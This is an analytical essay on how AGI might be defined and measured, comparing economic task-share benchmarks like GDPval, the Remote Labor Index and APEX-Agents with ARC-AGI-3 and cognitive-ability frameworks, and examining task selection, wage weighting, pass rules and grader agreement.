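A system could be generally intelligent and still fail a task-share test. People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet no single person outperforms professionals at most economically valuable work. An excellent lawyer usually cannot animate an advertisement, design a chip or run a restaurant kitchen. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) therefore compares an AI with one well-educated adult rather than with everyone's combined skills.

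A system could also pass a task-share test without being generally intelligent. A developer might train a model for one occupation after another until it could do most of them, but the model might still be unable to learn a job that nobody had trained it for.

### Skill that developers can buy

In *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, considers automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". Skill depends on practice and prior knowledge as well as intelligence. If one trainee learns bookkeeping in a week and another needs three years, they may get the same exam result, but the first is much better at learning. Similarly, a developer with enough training data can make a model more skilled without making it better at learning. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can,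 as efficiently as a human can.

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field if they contain enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check their answers. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so developers start with fields where the investment pays off, such as programming. If this is right, scores on a fixed list of paid tasks will rise as developers spend money on those tasks, whether or not the models get better at learning new ones.

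Results from spring 2026 fit this account. GPT-5.5 had the highest official GDPval score but only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### How GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games the foundation invented for the test. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by experimenting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and knowledge of law or accounting doesn't help.

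The score depends on how many moves the player needs, so an AI that tries moves at random scores badly even if it eventually wins. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who completed a level as the human baseline.

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor reported in April. The improvement came within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores:

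- Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard interface, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep.
- It scored 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7% when both models used that interface.

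ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the standard interface. But human players can remember why they made their earlier moves, while a model that loses its reasoning has to reconstruct it from notes, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions people play under. OpenAI had already complained about the standard interface in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even a tripled score would have left GPT-5.5 below 2%, so the interface alone cannot explain its poor result.

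With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep using more moves than people even after it learned to win. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but not necessarily with less effort, because the move count excludes internal reasoning and the complete run with the standard interface cost about $26,000.

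The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

This is consistent with what the foundation said beforehand, but it exposes a weakness in the foundation's approach. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target that requires new tests as AI improves. A sceptic can therefore always ask for another test, and nobody can tell in advance which result would be enough to establish AGI.

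Developers may also be able to raise puzzle scores by training models on many similar puzzles. The same paper suggests that this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. A model can generate puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times if necessary. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' usual code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation recommends making private test items very different from the public ones, which would also be good advice for designers of work tests.

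### Value that depends on law and prices

Morris and colleagues credit OpenAI's charter definition with focusing on what a system can do rather than how it works, and with offering economic value as a possible measure. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence have no clear economic value. Artistic creativity may lead to book sales, and emotional intelligence may help someone run a company, but they doubt that such indirect effects fully capture these abilities.

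Their other objection is that a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it, and law or custom may prevent that. This is a strong objection to a profit threshold, which Hendrycks and colleagues also reject, but a much weaker one to GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because they test models directly. In those two benchmarks, wages and freelance prices mainly influence which tasks the designers choose.

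Economic influence can mislead as a test of AGI because the mix of paid work changes. When most people worked on the land, a machine that could plough and harvest would have done a large share of all work without being generally intelligent.

Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. A system would fall short as long as testers could find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Developers could not prepare for it one task at a time. The system would also have to show that it can learn new skills, since nobody can train it for every use in advance. But they did not build this benchmark, and finding skilled people to compare with the AI on every new task would be expensive.

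### Measuring cognitive abilities directly

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a more concrete alternative, defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and quality of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate.

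Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a dropped glass bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
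| Working memory | answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
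| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that GDPval could not detect. A GDPval task supplies everything at once, so the model never needs to remember last week's corrections. An employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would be much less useful than you would guess from any one report. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers can partly hide this weakness by letting a model read a lot of text at once, but expect this to fail for work that takes days or weeks.

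Their method still requires choosing a list of tasks, weights and a threshold, as a task-share test does. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, and that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be severely limited. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total from 57% to zero.

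The list also does not fully answer ARC Prize's worry about learning. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, the fixed set of ten abilities prevents a system from passing on its best subjects alone. But the definition does not require the system to cope with new conditions.

In August 2026, the project's website still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Before GPT-6 came out, Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. He also doubted that 100% would be enough, because some abilities are hard to test.

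Cognitive tests can even give conflicting results for the same ability. GPT-4 scored 2 out of 10 for working memory in the table above. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), its successor GPT-4 Turbo did better than 99.9% of people on the working memory part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. Hendrycks and colleagues also test memory for images, sounds and long videos, which probably explains most of the difference. The choice of test items can therefore matter as much in a cognitive test as in a test of paid work.

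Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a sample of people on ten faculties and publishing the whole profile instead of a single total, so that a serious weakness stays visible. In March 2026 they considered existing tests inadequate for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and were still working on new ones.

### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

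Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a definition between the cognitive and economic ones. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs. Even with these exclusions, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it is well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

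In one test, Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had done this, but he stopped before the launch because he was afraid that customers would pay for a poor service. The experiment shows that Fable can plan a business but didn't test whether it can run one.

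Mollick also asked Fable for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless series of lessons and tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

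These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose himself, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the best models still lack judgement, even though Mollick's definition does not involve wages or employers.

### The case for keeping economic tests

Many decisions about AI depend on what it can do in the economy, regardless of how intelligent it is. A government preparing for unemployment needs to know which jobs AI can do, and cannot learn this from a high score for reasoning or memory. Todd argues that an AI able to do almost everything people do would be more like an increase in the labour force than a tool, and could speed up economic growth dramatically. Burnell and colleagues recommend tests on real work for predicting economic effects, and cognitive tests for explaining why models fail.

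Even a share of paid work is too broad a measure for safety decisions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want policy to depend on a few dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The people who do such work earn a small part of all wages, so a system could fail a task-share test badly and still be dangerous.

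Work tests also have more room left to measure progress:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's tasks done to employee standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 6.3% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% | 20.8% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 41.3% | none |

The Fable figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The best models now score almost the same on ARC-AGI-3, but their scores on the Remote Labor Index still differ clearly. The table also shows that a model can master unfamiliar games and still be unable to do most of these projects. The Next Web reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on one benchmark of economically weighted tasks, although it improved on AutomationBench.

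AI has not necessarily mastered cognitive tests in general. Without newer scores, nobody knows how current models would do on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Some work tests, including GDPx and Epoch's, stay difficult partly because of how their designers select tasks, while scores on GDPval are already close to the maximum.

### Words and facts

Part of the dispute is only about what "AGI" means. OpenAI and ARC Prize agree on Astra's scores but not on whether the AGI era has begun. No experiment can settle whether the term should refer to efficient learning, one adult's range of abilities or most paid work, or whether the definition should include physical work.

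Whether success at paid work carries over to new work is an empirical question. Mazeika and colleagues expect that it would, barring overfitting, but ARC Prize's argument implies that overfitting is a serious risk.

Researchers could test this by giving models and new hires the same unfamiliar job, with the same manual and feedback, and measuring how quickly each reaches the employer's standard. If models with high task-share scores learned as quickly as the new hires, those scores would be good evidence of general intelligence. If they learned much more slowly, the scores would measure only how well the models do work that existed when developers trained them.

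## Which work is sampled and how it is weighted

Scores on work tests depend heavily on which work the designers choose. All tasks in APEX-Agents share the same judge, scaffold and pass rule, but Vidgen and colleagues report that in January 2026, GPT-5 passed 27.3% of the investment banking tasks and only 12.3% of the consulting tasks.

The gaps between tests are even wider. In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), according to Brand and Burnham. Different pass rules explain part of these gaps, but nobody has measured how much. The selection rules would also be expected to produce wide gaps, because each test covers work that the others mostly leave out.

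### How GDPval chose its 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The largest is real estate, with 13.8%, and the smallest is information, with 5.4%. Together the nine produce about 76% of GDP. They do not include construction, transport or hospitality.

Patwardhan and colleagues matched each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. Within each sector, they then chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This favours large occupations over highly paid ones, so registered nurses qualify with $323 billion a year. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45. They say their budget did not allow them to cover more sectors and occupations.

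GDPval's matching of occupations to industries has some odd results. It files general managers, who work in every industry, under retail trade, together with private detectives, so a model's "retail trade" score only partly reflects work in shops.

To identify mostly digital occupations, the team had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not. It weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency, and accepted an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. The test could therefore include the entire wage bill of an occupation that barely met this threshold, but it excluded any occupation that fell just short, however many people it employed.

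Nursing passed this filter, although much of the work happens at the bedside. OpenAI compared the labels with an established classification of work and found that the more digital occupations involve more analysis and less manual work. This supports GPT-4o's general ordering of occupations, but not the choice of 60% as the cut-off.

The next table shows how much of O\*NET the 220 public tasks cover.

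| Unit | Listed | Covered by the public tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63% |
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71% |

Coverage appears higher when the unit is broader, because a single research assignment is enough to cover a whole work activity such as "Getting information". O\*NET lists about 19,000 tasks in all, so the 1,470 tasks are presumably those of the 44 chosen occupations. If so, the public set covers about 1% of all O\*NET tasks.

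Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 benchmarks to O\*NET and obtained a similar figure for GDPval, 24 of the 41 work activities. Its tasks fell in 11 of the 23 job families. GDPval still had the broadest coverage of any benchmark they examined, and all 43 together covered only 13 families.

### The largest share of paid work a perfect score could represent

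The 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI took its wage data from the May 2024 edition of the official statistics, so the total US wage bill should come from the same edition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025) gives 154,187,380 jobs with a mean annual wage of $67,920:

154,187,380 × $67,920 ≈ $10.5 trillion

$3 trillion ÷ $10.5 trillion ≈ 29%

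A perfect GDPval score could therefore represent at most about 29% of US wages. This holds only if success on 30 tasks per occupation means success at all the work in that occupation, including the work that GPT-4o labelled as not digital. If only digital tasks count, and they make up as little as 60% of each occupation, the share falls to about 17%.

The true shares are probably even lower, because the wage statistics leave out the self-employed, household workers and most of agriculture, which a full count of paid work would include. Winning every GDPval comparison would therefore not show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work in the United States.

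### What the other tests include and leave out

The RLI starts from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, instead of national statistics. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 18 of Upwork's 64 categories before collecting any projects. They wanted projects that one freelancer could finish alone, without talking to the client or testing the client's live systems. Graders also had to be able to judge the result immediately in a web browser. That excluded search engine optimisation, whose effects take time to appear, and desktop software.

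Brand and Burnham think the most notable of these criteria is the need to judge the output by eye or ear, which helps explain why the index contains so much video, sound and 3D design. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their mix of projects is much closer to real freelance work than that of earlier benchmarks. However, they count Upwork's categories, not its jobs, and acknowledge that the jobs are more often about software, so the index probably contains less programming than the market it represents.

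APEX-Agents has the narrowest selection, covering only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In 422 of its 480 tasks, the agent only has to reply with a message.

| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | US sectors and wage bills | Upwork's job categories | three highly paid professions |
| Main filter | at least 60% digital tasks | one freelancer, output that graders can see or hear | solvable with the supplied files |
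| Typical output | documents and spreadsheets | multimedia | a short written answer |

All three leave out physical work and nearly all dealings with other people. They also avoid private data and employers' own software. Mazeika and colleagues dropped most legal categories because they involve personal information, and 22 of the 33 workplaces in APEX-Agents contain only fictional companies. Brand and Burnham point out that removing confidential details may make the data simpler than what an employee handles.

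These omissions affect the scores in different directions. The RLI would probably show a higher automation rate if it included the writing projects its designers excluded, and might show a lower one if the AI had to interview the client first.

Benchmark designers generally favour work that is easy to test. In the sample that Wang and colleagues studied, tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ only 7.6% of American workers. Management is 88% digital by their estimate and accounts for a large share of wages, but it made up only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks. Legal work is 70% digital and made up 0.3% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since a program can check whether code runs more easily than whether a manager made a good decision.

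### Rating every occupation instead of testing a few

Before these tests existed, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) covered the whole economy with less effort by having tasks rated instead of having models attempt them. People and GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks that O\*NET listed for 1,016 occupations. A task counted as "exposed" if a language model could cut the time a person needs for it at least in half without lowering the quality.

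They estimated that a language model alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks to this degree. With software built on such models, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed depended greatly on which tools the raters considered. According to the human ratings, it was only 3% for a language model on its own, but as high as 49% when the raters also allowed for other generative models and additional software.

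Exposure is also a much weaker claim than outperforming people. An accountant who works twice as fast with AI is still doing the work. Eloundou and colleagues said that their measure does not distinguish helping workers from displacing them, and that they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the technology. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how researchers use these ratings, warns that others often omit such limits when citing the ratings. The ratings describe the models of early 2023, but Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) still used them to estimate that about 42% of jobs were exposed.

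Several researchers have since updated the ratings:

- *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) divides each task into three to six subtasks. Three language models then rate every subtask for four successive stages of AI capability.
- *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter question, which is whether a leading model with the usual tools could perform the task to a professional standard.
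- *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how well AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and first screens out physical work.

The new ratings are not necessarily more reliable. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the same tasks and rating instructions. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the models, and agreement was as low as 57%. GDPval's selection of occupations may have a similar weakness because it relied on one model's labels, although judging whether a task is digital is easier than estimating how much time AI would save.

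Much of the agreement between ratings comes from the obvious cases. The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* correlate at about 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but at only about 0.4 among the tasks that remain after physical work is screened out. Raters easily agree that AI will not do physical tasks such as bricklaying. They disagree much more about office work, and the verdict on AGI is likely to depend on those ratings.

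In *The AI jobs transition framework*, which covers occupations with 99.7% of US employment, OpenAI now calls exposure alone "too blunt a measure" for predicting which jobs AI will disrupt soon. OpenAI puts 18% of jobs at relatively high short-term risk of automation and expects another 12% to grow because of AI. Exposure ratings remain useful for finding work that no benchmark covers, but a task-share test needs evidence that a system can do the work.

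### Counting tasks, hours or wages

GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much toward the score as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. Weighting occupations by total wages would give the managers about 16% of the score and the concierges less than 0.1%.

Weighting by the number of workers would give yet another result. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States has about 3.8 million fast food and counter workers and 3.6 million general and operations managers. The two groups are similar in size, but the managers earn about four times as much in total.

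The banking and legal tasks in APEX-Agents show how the weights can change a ranking. There are 160 of each, so counting tasks gives the two professions equal weight. A legal task takes an expert 2.40 hours on average and a banking task 1.36, so weighting by hours gives law 64% of the weight. Lawyers earn $137 billion a year in total in the GDPval data, and financial and investment analysts earn $40 billion, so weighting by wages gives law 78%.

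| Model | By number of tasks | By hours | By wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.1% | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 19.6% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.2 leads when every task counts equally, but Gemini 3 Pro, which is better at legal work, leads on the other two measures. The differences are small, and the calculation is rough. It assumes each model does as well on long tasks as on short ones within a profession, and it uses the wages of all lawyers and analysts to represent corporate lawyers and investment bankers.

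The RLI reports results in dollars as well as projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these accounted for only $1,720 of the $143,991 clients had paid for the whole set, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but would have earned less, $858 compared with $1,180.

Weighting projects by dollars reflects economic value better than counting them, but it can make a score depend on very few results. Completing the most expensive project, which cost $22,500, would raise an AI's score by about 16 percentage points in the dollar measure but only 0.4 in the automation rate.

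How tasks are weighted within an occupation seems to matter less for exposure ratings. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Eloundou and colleagues weighted an occupation's tasks equally and showed that other weights hardly affected their results. Weights do make a difference for some occupations and measures, for example for data entry workers in Anthropic's usage data.

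The right weight depends on the purpose. Hours are a sensible choice for estimating how much labour AI could save, and the number of workers for estimating how many people it might affect. Wages and prices come closest to the meaning of "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter.

### A denominator that moves

Weights based on current wages change once AI takes over some of the work. Suppose the cold-storage firm from the first section has an annual wage bill of $1 million. AI passes the sales report, the complaints and the rota, which cost $350,000 in wages, and the firm hands them over. It then pays someone $50,000 to check the AI's work. A year later, a better model also passes the supply contract, which still costs $200,000 in wages.

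| Work in the denominator | Total wages | Wages for tasks the new model passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original five tasks | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | 55% |
| tasks people still do for pay | $700,000 | $200,000 | 29% |

The new model does most of the firm's work when measured against the original list, but less than a third when measured against the current payroll. That is below the 35% that the older, weaker model scored at the start. If firms keep handing over whatever AI does well, AI may never score "most" on a test that uses only current wages, no matter how capable it becomes.

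Rising wages can strengthen this effect. Eloundou and colleagues mention Baumol's cost disease, the theory that labour-intensive services such as healthcare and education become relatively more expensive when productivity rises elsewhere. Employers in those services have to raise wages to keep their staff, even though each worker produces no more than before. The cold-storage firm's repairs, which nobody has automated, could therefore make up a growing share of its wage bill.

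A test can avoid the problem with a dated basket, which is a list of tasks and weights that stays fixed from a stated date. *Execution and Evaluation* comes close to this by rating the AI of 2026 on the O\*NET task list of November 2021, from before generative AI was in wide use. The RLI has a measure called autoflation, which Mazeika and colleagues compare to a price index. It shows how much cheaper the fixed set of projects becomes when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one:

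autoflation = 1 − (total cost with the cheapest acceptable method ÷ total cost with human professionals)

If AI does a $200 project acceptably for $5, the project still counts as $200 in the second total, so work keeps its weight when AI makes it cheap.

A basket's wages should also come from the same date as its tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports a mean wage of $69,770. Dividing GDPval's $3 trillion by a total from this newer edition would make its share of the economy look slightly smaller, even though the test had not changed.

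A fixed basket goes out of date. A list from 2021 would not include checking the output of AI agents, which may become a large part of many jobs. Replacing tasks as AI masters them creates the opposite problem, as with the chart-making task that Epoch AI dropped. Testers could publish one score for the old basket and another for a new one, with the date of each. The first would show how much of the earlier economy's work AI can do, and the second would show whether people still have paid work that AI cannot do. OpenAI's 2018 charter does not specify which year's work a system has to outperform people at.

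### Whether physical work counts

Those who test systems directly mostly leave out physical work. Mollick excludes it from his definition of AGI, as do Morris and colleagues, and Agents' Last Exam covers only non-physical work. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave it out of the first version of GDPval, but they treat this as a limitation of that version and don't define economically valuable work as non-physical.

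Researchers who study the whole labour market usually include physical work. Wang and colleagues include it so that their map of the economy is complete, but they estimate digital and physical labour separately. Eloundou and colleagues rated physical tasks too. Frank (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, averaged their ratings by occupational group on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.07 for construction and extraction and 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

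The choice of tasks could decide whether a system qualifies. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, about 43% of O\*NET tasks score zero, largely because of the screen for physical work. A system that did all the other tasks better than people would score about 57% if every task counted equally. It would pass if "most" means more than half, but fail if the threshold is 60%.

Excluding physical work would also make GDPval look more comprehensive. Its occupations earn 29% of all US wages, but they would account for more than half of digital work if total wages for that work were less than $6 trillion. However, a developer whose system had passed only digital tasks could accurately claim only that it outperforms people at most digital work, which is narrower than the charter's claim.

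## Who grades the work and what counts as a pass

The same AI can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on what counts as a pass and whether a person or an AI grades the work.

### Four pass rules

The work tests use four different pass rules. GDPval has two, counting either outright wins alone or wins and ties together. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) passes work that a reasonable client would accept, and APEX-Agents requires the agent to meet every item in a rubric.

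Suppose the cold-storage firm asks an AI to draft its supply contract, and three lawyers compare the draft with one by a colleague. The AI's draft is correct on price, delivery and liability, and it's easier to read, but it doesn't specify whether the 30-day notice period is counted in working days. One lawyer prefers the AI's draft because it's clearer, one thinks the two are equally good, and one prefers the colleague's because of the notice period. All three think the firm could sign the AI's draft as it stands. The AI's draft meets 19 of the 20 items in the rubric.

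| Pass rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the expert's work | fail | only one of three lawyers prefers it |
| At least as good | pass | one prefers it and one calls it a tie |
| Acceptable to a reasonable client | pass | all three would let the firm sign it |
| All rubric items met | fail | the notice period is unclear |

If the undecided lawyer had preferred the colleague's draft, the AI's contract would fail the second rule but still pass the third. Such work is common. When experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost on GDPval, they most often called them acceptable but weaker.

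The RLI's scale partly combines the second and third rules, so it has no clear rating for work that is slightly weaker than the professional's but still acceptable to a client. Graders have to decide for themselves how to rate such work.

### What a rubric score can hide

The all-items rule is very sensitive to small errors. GDP.pdf, which tests models on questions about long professional documents, has about 13 criteria per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) counts a task only if the answer meets every criterion, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2%. If Astra's misses were independent of one another, it could have met about 92% of the criteria and still received that score.

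Partial credit has the opposite weakness, because a model can earn many points without finishing a task. The best models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements, but none completed a task to the employee standard.

An AI judge's mistakes also accumulate over a long rubric. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that involve reading drawings, charts and scans. Its rubrics have 71 items on average, and the AI judge wrongly fails about 2.1% of the items that human experts pass. If these errors were independent, a flawless deliverable would have only a 22% chance of passing all 71 items (0.979⁷¹). Singh and colleagues therefore report a weighted share of the items passed instead of an all-items score, which they call brittle.

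Meeting every item doesn't guarantee that the work is usable either. The supply contract could satisfy all 20 items and still include a discount the supplier never offered. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the RLI but abandoned them because a deliverable could meet the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

Artificial Analysis checks for invented facts separately in its version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. One AI judge lists possible false statements in the deliverable, and a second checks each against the case documents. A single serious invention reduces the task score to zero, even if the work meets every rubric item. The check does not cover citations to case law or statutes, so a contract could pass it and still be legally wrong.

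### How often human graders agree

To measure how consistent GDPval's expert graders are, Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgment as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders get an agreement score of 1 if they choose the same outcome, 0.5 if one chooses a win and the other a tie, and 0 if one chooses a win and the other a loss. Human graders averaged 70.8% agreement with each other. OpenAI's AI judge, based on GPT-5, averaged 65.7% agreement with the human graders.

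Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who flipped coins to choose between a win and a loss would agree 50% of the time. If they chose at random among a win, a tie and a loss, their average agreement would be 56%, because a tie earns half credit against either of the other outcomes. Human agreement was thus about 15 to 21 points above chance, and the AI judge's was 10 to 16 points above. The five-point gap between them is a quarter to a third of the human graders' margin over chance.

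Chance agreement is higher when a model nearly always loses. If a model won 12.5% of its comparisons, as GPT-4o did, and lost the rest, graders who voted at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this pattern to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's.

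The same problem makes the RLI's agreement figure less impressive than it looks. Its graders agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, when the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. At Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3%, chance agreement would be only about 52%, so an agreement figure for its projects would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

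RLI graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each evaluation, although most projects had taken professionals many hours. That was probably enough in 2025, when many deliverables had obvious faults and graders could stop as soon as they found a fatal one. A subtle mistake in an otherwise good architectural plan takes longer to find.

The RLI team rechecked every deliverable that passed, but it checked only a sample of 50 comparisons for work that graders had wrongly rejected, and found none. That result is still statistically consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time. The evidence that the 2025 scores were not too high is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were not too low.

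GDPval has so many comparisons per model that random differences of opinion between graders largely cancel out in the average score. Hiring more graders would not remove a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for longer documents.

### Comparing two documents or scoring one

Lawyers can often tell which of two documents is better even when a rubric gives them similar scores. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality and recruited 51 lawyers to grade the answers. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks against a rubric written by legal experts and, for other tasks, chose the better of two answers.

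| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Better answer chosen or scored higher | 67% | 54% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A single choice was right only two thirds of the time, but the combined choices put the three levels in almost exactly the intended order. The rubrics did badly mainly because most items did not separate good answers from weaker ones. In about three quarters of item-by-item comparisons, both answers received the same score.

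The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons with the lengths reversed. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' success above chance was associated with length. This association may not reflect bias, since careful legal work often covers more exceptions, but a model could also win comparisons by padding its documents.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, adds that the experiment varied every aspect of quality at once. Real answers often differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. The experiment therefore supports using direct comparison to judge overall quality, but provides less evidence on using it to find a missing clause.

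Graders can agree almost perfectly when rubric items are specific enough. In a study of 50 tasks from the Google DeepMind benchmark, human experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of items, most of which were checks of facts, figures or required content. But this agreement doesn't settle what good work is, because someone still has to decide which items to include. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics with an average of 10.7 items, and any two experts' rubrics differed by 3.6 items on average.

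### Blinding and presentation

A blind comparison is supposed to prevent graders' opinions of AI from affecting the result. OpenAI removed model names from GDPval's file names but did not change the style of the deliverables. OpenAI's models used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok referred to itself. A grader who recognised an AI's style could have become stricter or more generous, and nobody has measured which.

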